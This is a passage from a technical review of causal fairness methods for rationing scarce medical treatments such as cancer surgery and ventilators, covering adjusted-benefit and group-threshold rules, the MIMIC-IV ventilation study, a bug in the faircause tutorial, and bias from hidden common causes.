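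The group-threshold rule is guaranteed to produce actual outcomes at least as good as those of any other policy that stays within the budget and either keeps the gap within the limit or treats everyone in the disadvantaged group who has a positive benefit. The second option is allowed because a hospital may run out of women who would gain from surgery before it has narrowed the gap enough. It can then stop instead of operating on women it expects to harm.

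The best policy that meets the limit has a single cut-off for each group, because otherwise the hospital could replace patients who gain less with patients in the same group who gain more. Only the two cut-offs are then left to choose, and the rule picks the best pair that meets the limit. In the cancer model, lowering the men's cut-off below 0.21 and raising the women's above 0.12 would save more patients but exceed the limit. Moving them the other way would replace men who gain more than 0.21 with women who gain less than 0.12, and so save fewer patients.

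### Unequal treatment at equal benefit

Neither rule satisfies benefit fairness in its original sense once it has narrowed a gap. Under the adjusted-benefit rule, the cancer team operates on every woman whose actual benefit is between 0.10 and 0.23 and on no man in that range. Under the group-threshold rule, the team does the same for actual benefits between 0.12 and 0.21.

In the earlier example, women gain 0.05 less than men with matching records. If a hospital scores everyone as a man and sets the cut-off at 0.22, men need an actual benefit of 0.22 to be treated and women need 0.17. A hospital that chooses the adjusted-benefit rule has to accept this lower cut-off for women, because it has decided that a woman's actual benefit understates her claim to treatment.

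### Treating patients whom surgery is expected to harm

A low cut-off can cause a more serious problem, because the hospital may operate on patients whom surgery harms. Suppose women again gain 0.05 less than men, and the cut-off for adjusted benefit is 0.03. A woman with an actual benefit of −0.01 has an adjusted benefit of 0.04, so the hospital operates on her. Among 100 women like her, one fewer would survive with surgery than without it.

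The operation also takes a place from someone else. The hospital reaches this stage of the algorithm only if the budget cannot cover everyone with a positive benefit, so some patients who would gain miss out. If one of them is a man with a benefit of 0.02, choosing her over him lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.03 and leaves her worse off too.

This cannot happen while the cut-off is higher than the most the adjustment adds to anyone's benefit. A hospital could also refuse to treat anyone whose actual benefit is negative. But it would then refuse this woman and treat a man whose adjusted benefit is also 0.04, which violates counterfactual benefit fairness. The hospital should violate it here, since a patient gains nothing from a fair chance at an operation that is likely to hurt her. The group-threshold rule avoids the problem because its cut-offs never fall below zero.

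### When patients change places

The adjustment can also reorder two patients in the same group, so that the one with the higher actual benefit has the lower adjusted benefit. Plecko and Bareinboim call this counterfactual crossing.

Suppose benefit depends on severity, w, and age, z, each measured from 0 to 1:

benefit for men = 0.20w + 0.10z

benefit for women = 0.10w + 0.20z

A hospital has one operation left and two women who need it. One has the most severe illness and is in the youngest group, and the other has the mildest illness and is in the oldest:

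| | Severity | Age | Actual benefit | Benefit if scored as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger woman | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Older woman | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Under the adjusted-benefit rule, the hospital operates on the younger woman, who gains half as much as the older woman would. This choice does not make men and women more equal, because one woman has surgery either way. Under the group-threshold rule, the hospital would choose the older woman.

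Two women cross, or change places in the ranking, only if the adjustment adds more to the lower-ranked woman's benefit than to the other's, by more than the gap between their actual benefits. A constant direct effect therefore never causes crossing. The adjustment in the cancer model preserves the order of women's severity, so it doesn't cause crossing either.

Without crossing, each group has the same order under both rankings, so the two rules usually select the same people. If both rules treat 40 women, for example, they treat the same 40, those at the top of the women's order. The same is true of the men.

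This argument depends on both rules treating the same number of people from each group, which Plecko and Bareinboim take for granted in their proof. It holds when the adjustment narrows the gap without reversing it and the group-threshold rule does not have to stop at zero, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, with actual benefits spread evenly from 0 to 0.20 in both groups. The women are sicker, but they gain 0.05 less than men with matching records. If the hospital can operate on half of the patients, a single cut-off on actual benefit selects half of each group.

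Scoring everyone as a man moves the women's benefits to between 0.05 and 0.25. The cut-off becomes 0.125, and the adjusted-benefit rule selects 62.5% of the women and 37.5% of the men. The group-threshold rule takes that 25-point gap as its limit. The original selection has a gap of zero, so the group-threshold rule keeps it unchanged. The two rules therefore choose different people, even though no two patients of the same sex have changed order.

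### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Harm and crossing are examples of a broader problem that Nilforoshan and colleagues studied. They consider stakeholders who agree on which people are worth selecting and how to rank people within each group, but who may disagree on how much extra weight to give one group. In college admissions, for example, all of them might want more graduates, while only some also care strongly about diversity.

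They prove that a policy can be efficient for such a class only if it amounts to one cut-off for each group, with no cut-off below zero. Under any other policy, the decision-maker could swap two members of the same group, or drop someone with a negative value, and every stakeholder would prefer the result.

Causal definitions of fairness usually conflict with this condition. With two groups, a decision-maker sets two cut-offs, but the budget determines the second once the first is chosen. A fairness definition typically imposes several equations, such as equal admission rates at each level of some characteristic. The one free cut-off can satisfy them all only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break the match. This is why, as noted earlier, policies that satisfy principal fairness or counterfactual equalized odds are worse for every stakeholder in almost every population.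 Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same for path-specific fairness, which requires decisions to stay the same on average if the attribute changes along chosen pathways.

Their simulation has 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores. Under each fairness definition, even the best policy left the college with fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. Under two of the definitions, the college had to use a lottery that gave every applicant a one-half chance of admission.

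The lottery follows from what the definition requires for the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Their chance must equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, over all the test scores they might have had there. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it equals the maximum. So if those applicants could have had any score there, everyone in the other group must also have the highest chance. By the same reasoning in the other direction, so must everyone in the first group.

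This would affect the cancer team if the severity a woman would have as a man were unrelated to her actual severity. Guaranteeing every patient the same average chance in both worlds would then require a lottery. The team avoids this by assuming that women keep their rank, so that each woman would have exactly one severity as a man. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but expect them to be rare in practice.

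### How much of this applies to direct effects

A hospital that removes only the direct effect faces a much weaker requirement. A woman keeps her own age and severity in the hypothetical world, so the hospital only has to give men and women with matching records the same chance of treatment. Any ranking that ignores sex meets this requirement without a lottery.

The theorem about almost every population does not settle this case. It covers all the ways people's characteristics could differ from those they would have had in another group. Cases where the characteristics stay exactly the same are a negligible part of these, so they could all be exceptions. The theorem also requires a patient's benefits as a man and as a woman to vary somewhat independently, which they don't if both depend only on severity or if they always differ by 0.05.

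The result about cut-offs does apply, because it covers every policy. If removing the direct effect amounts to one non-negative cut-off on actual benefit for men and another for women, the policy is best for some stakeholder who gives one group a fixed bonus. If the hospital treats a patient with a negative benefit, or if crossing changes who is above the cut-off, every stakeholder in the class would prefer another policy, including those who care most about treating women.

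The direction of the bonus also matters. When women benefit more, as with the heart devices discussed earlier, scoring everyone as a man takes treatment away from women and lowers the total benefit. Someone who favours women would reject that policy, and so would someone who gives both groups equal weight.

Ranking patients by adjusted benefit does not generally help them most, even among rankings that ignore sex. The best such ranking uses the average gain among all patients with the same record. As shown earlier, a hospital gets this score by leaving sex out of a correct benefit estimate, so severity can stand in for sex. A hospital may have to choose between removing such proxies and saving as many patients as a sex-blind ranking can.

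The example with severity and age shows the cost when proxies are not an issue. Suppose both characteristics are spread evenly and independently among men and among women, the groups are the same size, and the hospital can operate on half of the patients:

| Ranking | Additional survivors per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|
| Actual benefit | 204 |
| Average of the benefits for men and women | 200 |
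| Everyone scored as a man | 197 |
| Lottery | 150 |

Each of these rankings gives surgery to half of the men and half of the women. Scoring everyone as a man loses seven lives per 1,000 operations without giving women any more operations. It ensures that a man and a woman with the same record get the same decision, but ranking by average benefit also ensures this and loses four lives per 1,000 operations.

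### Whether the objective is itself unfair

A defender of the adjusted-benefit rule can reply that these comparisons treat the estimated benefit as the right measure. If women gain less because of poor aftercare, the defender may deny that the shortfall should count against them at all, and would then rank two women by what each would gain with proper care. The stakeholders in Nilforoshan and colleagues' result agree on a different ranking, so the result does not apply to this defender.

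The reply is convincing if the hospital is about to correct the aftercare, or if it is measuring the wrong outcome. A hospital that counted an operation as successful only if the patient returned to paid work would undervalue operations on people who care for relatives at home. But the hospital should choose a better outcome before it adjusts for sex.

The reply is much weaker when the outcome is survival and the aftercare will stay poor. In the example of the two women, the hospital would pass over the one who gains 0.20 to correct an injustice to the one who gains 0.10. The woman passed over belongs to the same disadvantaged group and did nothing to cause the injustice.

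Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to put a concern for equality directly into the objective. In the cancer model, the 20-point limit is equivalent to adding 0.09 to every woman's benefit, and equal shares are equivalent to adding 0.14. A hospital that states its policy in this form has to say how much expected survival it would give up to treat a woman instead of a man. The group-threshold rule leads to the same kind of policy, but the hospital chooses the gap first and learns that amount afterwards.

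### Constraining the policy instead of the score

Other researchers restrict the policy instead of adjusting the benefit estimate. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two requirements. Its version of action fairness requires that people with matching records have the same chance of treatment whatever their group, which removing a direct effect also achieves. Outcome fairness requires that people with matching records have the same expected outcome under the policy. This is stricter than counterfactual benefit fairness, which permits differences in survival that treatment does not affect.

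They prove that a policy can meet both requirements only if, for every record, neither group does better both with and without treatment. Suppose that, for patients with a certain record, survival is as follows:

| | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 80% |
| Women | 50% | 75% |

Women do better without surgery and men do better with it, so the hospital can equalise survival by choosing the right chance of surgery, p:

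40 + 40p = 50 + 25p

The solution is p = 2/3, which gives both groups a survival rate of 67%. The hospital would have to operate on two thirds of these patients, regardless of its budget or how much other patients might gain. If women had an 85% survival rate with surgery, they would do better in both columns, and no value of p would work.

Since both requirements can rarely hold exactly, Bian and colleagues look for policies where reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other. From these, they choose the policy with the best average outcome. Fairness therefore takes priority over outcomes, and their method selects a policy that meets both requirements even if it helps few people.

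The method was tested on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with admissions capped at the 179 places in the original data. Unfairness in decisions was measured as the average squared difference between the chances of admission for men and women with matching records. When every decision is a definite yes or no, this equals the share of records for which changing the applicant's gender would change the decision.

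| Policy | Applicants who later work in start-ups | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average outcome | 23% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | 22% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Competing method for fair decisions only | 15% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The double-fairness policy removed most of the unfairness in decisions but worsened the outcome by one percentage point. The data set is small, and these results are estimates from a fitted model. In a second test, on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, the method reduced unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 in decisions and from 1.14 to 0.18 in outcomes. The researchers had to simulate the premiums and included an adjustment for gender, so this test is weak evidence of how much unfairness real insurers could remove.

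*FairITR* instead equalises the share of each group that gets each treatment. One neural network recommends treatments, while another predicts a person's group from the first network's internal calculations. Training rewards the first network for good outcomes and for making this prediction difficult, and also penalises it when its outputs vary with group.

One test used data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, with four possible combinations of the drugs. The protected attribute was whether the patient lived in one of the world's 30 richest countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the groups' treatments was 0.04 under the new method and between 0.07 and 0.22 under four conventional ones. The estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months was 38.4% under the new method, slightly higher than the 37.3% to 37.9% under the conventional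 ones.

Equal shares did not worsen outcomes here, partly because the choice of drugs made little difference to them. The method also sets no limit on how many people can have a treatment. Its results therefore do not show how much equal shares would worsen outcomes in a hospital that cannot operate on everyone and whose patients differ greatly in how much they would benefit.

In the same experiments, leaving the protected attribute out of the model reduced the difference between groups from 0.22 to 0.08 for one conventional method in the stroke data. In an email marketing trial with 64,000 customers, it reduced the difference only from 0.50 to 0.48.

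### Several treatments, doses and repeated decisions

Plecko and Bareinboim cover a single decision between treatment and no treatment, and leave continuous decisions, such as doses, for future work. A hospital could extend the adjusted-benefit rule to several treatments by calculating the adjusted benefit of each one compared with none. If the treatments used different amounts of the budget, the hospital could no longer rank patients by benefit alone. For example, an operation that takes two theatre slots and raises one patient's chance of survival by 0.30 achieves less than two one-slot operations that each add 0.20. For doses, the hospital would have to compare what each patient gains from the next unit of the drug.

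When decisions are repeated, an earlier decision can affect a mediator for a later one. If a hospital gives women fewer operations this year, more of them may return next year with severe illness, and their severity is a mediator for the second decision. The hospital has to decide whether to treat the part of their severity caused by the first decision as unfair, and the standard fairness model does not represent that part separately. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, discussed above, handles two successive decisions by removing unfair effects from the modelled population.

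Bian and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues for learning counterfactually fair policies over many decisions. Both teams have to estimate what a person's record would have been in another group, and they make similar assumptions to do so. Bian's team assumes that changing someone's group shifts each characteristic by the difference between the group averages. In the cancer model, this would raise every woman's severity by 1/3. A woman with a severity of 0.4 would have 0.73 as a man, compared with 0.80 if women kept their rank. A woman with a severity of 0.8 would have 1.13, which is above the top of the scale.

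### Which rules need to know the patient's sex

A hospital can remove a direct effect without knowing a new patient's sex. It still needs to know the patient's sex to check that it doesn't expect treatment to harm them, and to calculate actual benefits when the budget may be large enough to treat everyone who would gain.

Removing an indirect effect does require the patient's sex, because the cancer team must know that a patient is a woman before it can work out what her severity would have been if she were a man. The group-threshold rule also requires the patient's sex whenever the cut-offs for men and women differ.

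This could matter under American law. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, on patient care decision support tools under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. As issued, it prohibits covered health providers from using such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The department first issued rules under this section in 2016 and replaced them in 2020 and 2024, so a hospital should check which version is in force.

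The 2024 text does not ban protected characteristics as inputs. A hospital using group thresholds would clearly have a tool that uses one, and would need to justify making different decisions for a man and a woman with the same expected benefit. A tool that scores everyone at a reference value does not take the new patient's sex as an input, which may make it easier to defend. But the general prohibition still applies, and this tool can also lead to different decisions for a man and a woman with the same expected benefit.

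## Mechanical ventilation in intensive care

A mechanical ventilator breathes for patients who can't get enough air on their own. Hospitals can run short of ventilators in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and studies from several countries suggest that doctors ventilate women less often than men. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore chose ventilation for the only published application of counterfactual benefit fairness to real patients.

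The data come from MIMIC-IV, a database that includes intensive care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study excluded patients who went on a ventilator as soon as they entered intensive care. Of the remaining 50,827 patients, 5,404 (10.6%) went on a ventilator within 48 hours.

### From oxygen readings to benefit

Sex is the protected attribute in this study, and age is the only confounder. The three mediators are respiratory rate, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, and the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing.

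The outcome comes from oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. For ventilated patients, Plecko and Bareinboim took the saturation over the three hours after ventilation began. The other patients had no such starting time, so they used the three hours after a reference point, 12 hours after admission. They then calculated

Y = 0 if saturation is 97 or more

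Y = −(saturation − 97)² otherwise

A patient at 94% saturation scores −9, and a patient at 90% scores −49. Because of the squaring, the same improvement counts for more in patients with lower saturation. Raising saturation from 90% to 94% adds 40 points, while raising it from 93% to 97% adds 16.

All the benefit estimates come from one model made of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are built one at a time, each to correct the errors of the earlier trees. The model predicts Y from sex, age, the mediators and whether the patient received ventilation. The estimated benefit is the difference between its predictions with and without ventilation.

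### Existing practice and two alternatives

The share of men the hospital ventilated was 2.2 percentage points higher than the share of women. If about half the cohort were men, the rates were roughly 11.7% for men and 9.5% for women. Plecko and Bareinboim divided the patients into ten groups by estimated benefit and found that women were less likely than men to get a ventilator in every group. They describe this as a possible bias.

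They next constructed a policy to satisfy benefit fairness while ventilating 10.6% of patients, the same share as the hospital had. The policy assigns ventilation to everyone in the top 10% by estimated benefit and gives both men and women in the next 1% a 60% chance of receiving it. It satisfies the definition only approximately, because the patients in this lottery have close but not identical benefits.

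For the adjusted policy, they scored every patient as a man and ranked the patients again. The gaps between men and women under each policy, in percentage points, were:

| Part of the gap | Existing practice | Benefit-fair policy | Adjusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Indirect | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Spurious | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Most of the narrowing came from ranking patients by unadjusted benefit, which reduced the gap by 1.3 points. Removing the direct effect reduced it by another 0.2. In a cohort of this size, the first change gives about 160 more women a ventilator and the second about 25 more, although these numbers are rough because the published figures are rounded. The indirect part of the gap doubled under the benefit-fair policy. Men in the cohort were more severely ill, and that policy gave more weight to the effects of severity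 than the hospital's doctors had.

The gap in average benefit was 0.33 on the squared scale, also in men's favour. The direct route contributed 0.08, the indirect route 0.21 and the spurious route 0.04. The direct effect is tiny on average, slightly smaller than the benefit of raising one patient's saturation from 96.7% to 97%. But this average includes many patients who had little to gain from a ventilator, and the effect could be larger among those near the cut-off.

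Plecko and Bareinboim remove this direct effect to demonstrate the method, without arguing that the effect is unfair. As in the aftercare example, a hospital could defend the adjustment more easily if women gained less because of worse care than if the cause were biological. Worse care is a possible cause here, because formulas for matching the size of each breath to the patient's body tend to overestimate women's lung capacity, and staff might therefore set women's ventilators badly.

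### The faircause software

Plečko and Bareinboim provide worked examples for their software, including one on ventilators with the MIMIC-IV data. The software is a package called faircause for the programming language R. An analyst can repeat the main steps of the study as follows:

1. Pass the records to the function `fair_decisions`, stating which columns hold the attribute, confounders, mediators, treatment and outcome. The function fits boosted trees and estimates each patient's benefit.
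2. Use `autoplot` to chart how the gap in treatment or in benefit divides into its three parts, or to compare treatment rates for men and women with similar benefit.
3. Use `predict` with a budget, such as 0.106, to obtain the benefit-fair policy.
4. For the adjusted policy, set every patient's sex to male before estimating the benefit, then rank the patients by the result.

The analyst can give `fair_decisions` a formula to apply to the outcome, such as the penalty for saturation below 97%. Applying the formula to the average saturation, instead of averaging the patients' penalties, can give the wrong result. If half of a group of patients are at 99% and half are at 91%, their average penalty is 18, but the penalty for their average saturation of 95% is only 4. The model in the published study avoids this error by predicting the penalty itself.

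*Outcome Control*, a tutorial for the package, works through the cancer-surgery example with 5,000 simulated patients. It estimates benefit with a logistic regression that lets the effect of surgery vary with severity. Ranking by this estimate selects 75.1% of the men and 23.7% of the women, close to the true 75% and 25%. After adjusting for severity, the code selects 50% of each group.

The code contains a mistake that can't be seen from these equal shares. Keeping the women in the same order of severity requires each woman's rank, which R's `rank` function gives. The tutorial instead uses `order`, which lists the patients' original positions from lowest to highest severity. For three women with severities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, `rank` gives 3, 1, 2 and `order` gives 2, 3, 1. The woman with the mildest cancer would get the highest adjusted severity.

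With thousands of patients, using `order` instead of `rank` effectively shuffles the women's adjusted severities. Their distribution still matches the men's, so the code selects equal shares of women and men, but it chooses half of the women more or less at random. In the cancer model, that would lower the overall survival rate from 51.6% to 50.0%. The mistake would not affect the ventilation study, which removes only a direct effect and so doesn't need ranks.

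### Whether doctors ventilate women less often elsewhere

Plecko and Bareinboim cite a 2022 review by Lucy Modra and colleagues as evidence of possible bias. The review is also a chapter of Modra's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sex differences in the ICU patient population in Australia and New Zealand*. Across 12 studies with 370,601 patients, women's odds of invasive ventilation (through a tube in the airway) were 0.83 times men's. In the six studies that adjusted for differences such as age and severity, the ratio was 0.89. About three quarters of all the studies in the review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, but the three with adjusted results and no high risk of bias also gave a ratio of 0.89.

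The Boston figures are similar. If half of the cohort were men, the total gap of 2.2 points would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.79, and the direct part to about 0.84. In an older American study, *Association of gender with outcomes in critically ill patients*, 40.1% of men and 37.9% of women received mechanical ventilation, also a gap of 2.2 points, although the women were slightly more ill on average.

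A larger study by Modra, Higgins and colleagues (2023) found a much wider gap. It examined 699,535 admissions in Australia and New Zealand and adjusted for severity, diagnosis, hospital, year and any existing limits on a patient's treatment. Women's odds of invasive ventilation were 0.64 times men's. Excluding patients ventilated on their first day, which makes the group somewhat more like the Boston cohort, raised the ratio to 0.68.

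The gap between women and men also depends on the illness. In *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (2025), which covers 303,875 Swedish patients, the adjusted female-to-male ratio for ventilation was 0.86 overall. It was 0.97 for sepsis, which is statistically compatible with no difference, and 1.09 for acute brain injury, where women were more likely than men to get a ventilator.

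The Boston model doesn't include diagnosis. Sex affects which illnesses bring people into intensive care, so diagnosis would be another mediator, and adding it to the model could make some of the 1.6-point direct effect indirect. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 13.7% of the men and 5.5% of the women were in intensive care after heart surgery. But diagnosis can't explain the whole gap in those countries, because the ratio of 0.64 is already adjusted for it.

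Some women may receive a different kind of breathing support. Verma (2026), in *Female ICU Patients Show Similar Survival Despite Receiving Less Invasive Organ Support*, reports on a study of 82,151 patients in India, where doctors used invasive ventilation for 22.2% of women and 26.3% of men, but noninvasive ventilation, usually through a mask, for 11.7% of women and 9.7% of men. The title of a study from Taiwan, *Women receive more trials of noninvasive ventilation for acute respiratory failure*, describes the same pattern. In Australia and New Zealand, however, women were also slightly less likely than men to receive noninvasive ventilation. Plecko and Bareinboim don't say whether their figures include noninvasive ventilation.

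It is also unclear whether being ventilated less often harms women. After adjustment, women in Australia and New Zealand were slightly less likely than men to die in hospital (odds ratio 0.94). In Sweden they were slightly more likely to die within 30 days (odds ratio 1.03), and in India there was no significant difference. Modra and colleagues conclude that the more conservative treatment may not harm women.

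They found the widest gap among the less severely ill half of patients, where women's odds of invasive ventilation were 0.53 times men's, against 0.76 in the other half. Doctors might be ventilating some of these men unnecessarily. If so, a hospital should ventilate fewer men, and it would have no reason to give their ventilators to women who don't need them either. The Boston analysis couldn't reveal unnecessary ventilation because its alternative policies ventilate as many patients as the hospital did, and it treats any rise in oxygen saturation towards 97% as a gain.

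Patients' wishes may also explain part of the difference. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 8.3% of women and 7.2% of men had a limit on their treatment when they entered intensive care. Modra notes that doctors set most of these limits because of a patient's other illnesses or prognosis, and that only about 5% reflect the patient's advance directive. The Boston model includes no information about limits, so it could give a high rank to someone who had refused a ventilator.

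### A direct effect of zero by construction

Sex has a direct effect of zero under any policy that ignores it, including ranking patients by age alone or drawing lots. The zero under the adjusted policy therefore doesn't show that the method worked well.

It would be more useful to know how the policies affect patients. Plecko and Bareinboim could have estimated this from their model by multiplying each patient's chance of ventilation under each policy by the estimated benefit and averaging the results. They don't report this figure, so a reader can't tell how much the adjustment would reduce oxygenation. By the model's estimates, the adjusted policy can't improve on the benefit-fair policy, apart from small differences due to the lottery. The loss may be small, since the direct effect is small on average.

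The study does not compare its benefit estimates with a randomised trial. Doctors could not ethically withhold a ventilator from someone who would die without it, but they could randomise patients to earlier or later ventilation when the best time is uncertain. The study also omits two comparisons that need no new data. A comparison with the group-threshold rule would show whether the adjustment changed the order of patients within each sex, and scoring everyone as a woman would show how much the choice of reference value matters.

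The study doesn't test the method under real scarcity either. The budget of 10.6% is the share of patients the hospital chose to ventilate, and Plecko and Bareinboim give no evidence that it had run out of ventilators. If it had enough, it could have ventilated more women without ventilating fewer men.

### Three hours of oxygen saturation

Oxygen saturation three hours later is a weak substitute for survival. A ventilator can raise a patient's oxygen quickly and still cause an infection or lung injury days afterwards. Staff can also raise saturation by increasing the oxygen in the air they give, so the readings partly reflect how they use the ventilator. (The readings themselves can be inaccurate too.)

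The choice of 97% is debatable. According to *Conservative versus liberal oxygen therapy for mechanically ventilated patients* (2026), a review of randomised trials, there is too little evidence to tell whether ventilated patients do better with more oxygen or less. If doctors deliberately keep a patient at 94%, the formula gives a penalty of 9, as if the treatment had partly failed.

Doctors also ventilate patients for reasons other than low oxygen. An unconscious patient may need a breathing tube to keep stomach contents out of the lungs, and Modra notes that delaying the tube can lead to pneumonia. If this patient's saturation is 98%, the outcome is already at its maximum of 0, so ventilation can't improve it. A hospital that ranked patients by this measure might leave the patient without a ventilator.

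### Comparing patients who started from different points

Plecko and Bareinboim also calculated each patient's average saturation in the three hours before ventilation or the reference point, but they don't list it among the variables in the model. Omitting it could seriously distort the benefit estimates. Suppose a group of patients have the same age and mediators. Doctors ventilate those whose saturation has fallen to 88%, and it rises to 94%. The others stay at 96% without a ventilator. The average outcome is −9 with ventilation and −1 without it, so the model estimates a benefit of −8. If the ventilated patients would otherwise have stayed at 88%, their outcome without ventilation would have been −81, and their actual benefit is −9 − (−81) = 72.

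The same problem could create a false difference between men and women. Suppose doctors wait longer before ventilating women:

| | Before ventilation | After ventilation | Unventilated patients | Estimated benefit | Actual benefit for those ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92% | 96% | 96% | 0 | 24 |
| Women | 88% | 94% | 96% | −8 | 72 |

The model would estimate that men gain more from ventilation, although the women who received it gained three times as much. Scoring everyone as a man would remove this false difference, but the hospital would still rank patients by estimates that were badly wrong for both sexes.

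There is some evidence that doctors wait longer to ventilate women. In the Australian and New Zealand data, women were less severely ill than men on average (severity scores of 48.7 and 51.2), but among patients on invasive ventilation they were more severely ill (60.8 and 58.6). A direct effect as small as 0.08 could easily come from a difference like this. The model includes the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which should reduce the distortion because it is closely related to saturation. How much it helps depends on how long before ventilation the blood sample was taken.

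Another difficulty is that patients are compared from hour 12 but count as unventilated only if they stay off a ventilator for the full 48 hours. A patient who is stable at hour 12 but deteriorates and needs a ventilator at hour 20 belongs to the ventilated group. The unventilated group therefore contains only patients who would manage without a ventilator for another 36 hours, which no doctor could know at hour 12. Their good oxygen readings make going without a ventilator look safer than it is.

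A better analysis would compare patients at the same hour of their stay. At hour 12, for example, it would match patients about to go on a ventilator with patients who had similar saturation and were not, including those who would need one later. The analyst would repeat this for each hour and follow both groups until they died or left hospital. Hidden common causes and differences in who reaches intensive care could still bias the results, but the analysis would estimate the effect of the choice a doctor faces, which is whether to start ventilation now or wait.

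## Hidden common causes

A doctor deciding whether to ventilate a patient can see things that never enter the records, such as how quickly the patient is tiring. If these things influence the doctor's choice and also predict survival, they are hidden common causes of treatment and outcome, and more records of the same kind will not correct the estimated benefit. Randomly assigning the treatment would solve this problem, but it would not address the other hidden common causes that a hospital must rule out to remove the protected attribute's direct effect.

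### What each calculation assumes

Plecko and Bareinboim assume the whole standard fairness model from the start, and it allows only one hidden link, between the attribute and the confounders. A hospital doesn't need every part of that assumption for every calculation:

| Calculation | No hidden common cause of | Would a randomised trial of the treatment ensure this? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Treatment and outcome | Yes |
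| Removing the direct effect | Also mediator and outcome | No |
| | Also attribute and outcome, beyond the recorded confounders | No |
| Separating indirect from spurious effects | Also attribute and mediator, beyond the recorded confounders | No |

The hospital estimates benefit by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same record. To remove the direct effect of sex, it also compares men and women with the same record. These men and women must not differ in unrecorded ways that affect benefit, unless sex itself causes the difference.

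The model also assumes that the attribute and the mediator have no hidden common causes. If a hidden cause affected only these two variables, the adjustment for the direct effect would still be correct, but the analyst would mistake part of the spurious effect for an indirect effect, or part of the indirect effect for a spurious one. The hidden cause would distort the direct effect only if it also influenced the outcome.

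An unrecorded consequence of sex is harmless if it affects only the outcome, because its influence then counts as part of the direct effect. It causes a problem if it also affects a recorded mediator, because it is then a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In the resynchronisation example, heart size is probably a hidden common cause if a hospital records QRS duration but not heart size, since a larger heart can lengthen QRS duration and change how much the device helps.

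The assumption that the attribute and the outcome have no hidden common causes is easier to defend for sex than for race. Chance largely determines a person's sex at conception, whereas race is correlated with family wealth, place of birth and many other factors that may affect health.

### A direct effect that does not exist

Suppose the benefit of surgery depends only on robustness, a general physical strength that nobody records. The benefit is 0.30 for robust patients and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of the men and half of the women are robust.

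Robust people put up with symptoms for longer, so 80% of them are severely ill when doctors find the disease, whatever their sex. Among the others, 40% of the men are severely ill but only 20% of the women, perhaps because frailer women see a doctor sooner than frailer men do. The severity readings are accurate, unlike those from the faulty test discussed earlier. For every 100 men and 100 women, the hospital has these patients:

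| | Robust | Not robust | Share robust | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill men | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.233 |
| Severely ill women | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.260 |
| Mildly ill men | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0.150 |
| Mildly ill women | 10 | 40 | 20% | 0.140 |

Sex has no effect on anyone's benefit. But the hospital can estimate the last column and cannot see the columns for robustness, so it will conclude that being a woman adds 0.027 to the benefit in severe illness and subtracts 0.010 in mild illness. The error arises because few of the frailer women are severely ill, which makes severe illness better evidence of robustness in a woman than in a man. Statisticians call this collider bias because the arrows from sex and robustness meet at severity.

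The formulas for dividing the gap between women and men also give wrong results. Averaged over the men's records, they attribute +0.012 to the direct route and −0.012 to the indirect route. These add up to the true gap of zero, but each contribution should also be zero.

If the hospital now scores everyone as a man, a severely ill woman's benefit falls from 0.260 to 0.233. This is wrong even by the method's own standard, because she would have been just as robust and gained just as much if she had been a man. Her correct adjusted benefit is still 0.260.

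This mistake leads to more deaths. Suppose there are as many women as men, and the hospital can operate on a quarter of all patients. Ranking by unadjusted benefit gives all the operations to severely ill women and saves 260 people per 1,000 operations. After the adjustment, severely ill men and women tie, and choosing among them by lottery saves about 245.

Robust men could reasonably object to a ranking that gives them no operations. The hospital could fix this by measuring robustness. It could then offer surgery only to robust patients, both men and women, and save 300 people per 1,000 operations. The false direct effect would also disappear, because equally robust men and women benefit equally.

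A randomised trial would not reveal the mistake. If researchers assigned surgery by coin toss, robust patients would be no more likely than others to get it, so the trial would correctly estimate the benefit for each row of the table. Those estimates would be the same as before, 0.260 for severely ill women and 0.233 for severely ill men. The mistake would remain because randomising surgery does not remove the link between robustness and severity. To remove that link, researchers would have to assign severity at random, which is impossible.

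A hidden common cause can also mask a real direct effect. If surgery helped every woman 0.027 less than an equally robust man, severely ill men and women would appear to benefit equally, and the hospital would find no direct effect to remove at that level of severity.

The hidden factor causes this problem only if it changes the benefit. If robustness raised survival by the same amount with and without surgery, it would cancel out of the benefit, and men and women with the same record would still be comparable. It could still bias the estimated benefit if surgeons chose patients partly by robustness.

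### Who gets into the records

The same error can arise from how patients enter the data. Suppose that, in the example above, only the severely ill come to the hospital. Its records then contain only the first two rows of the table, where women gain 0.027 more than men, although there is no such difference among everyone with the disease. The hospital would find this false direct effect even if its model never used severity, and would also find it in a trial among its own patients.

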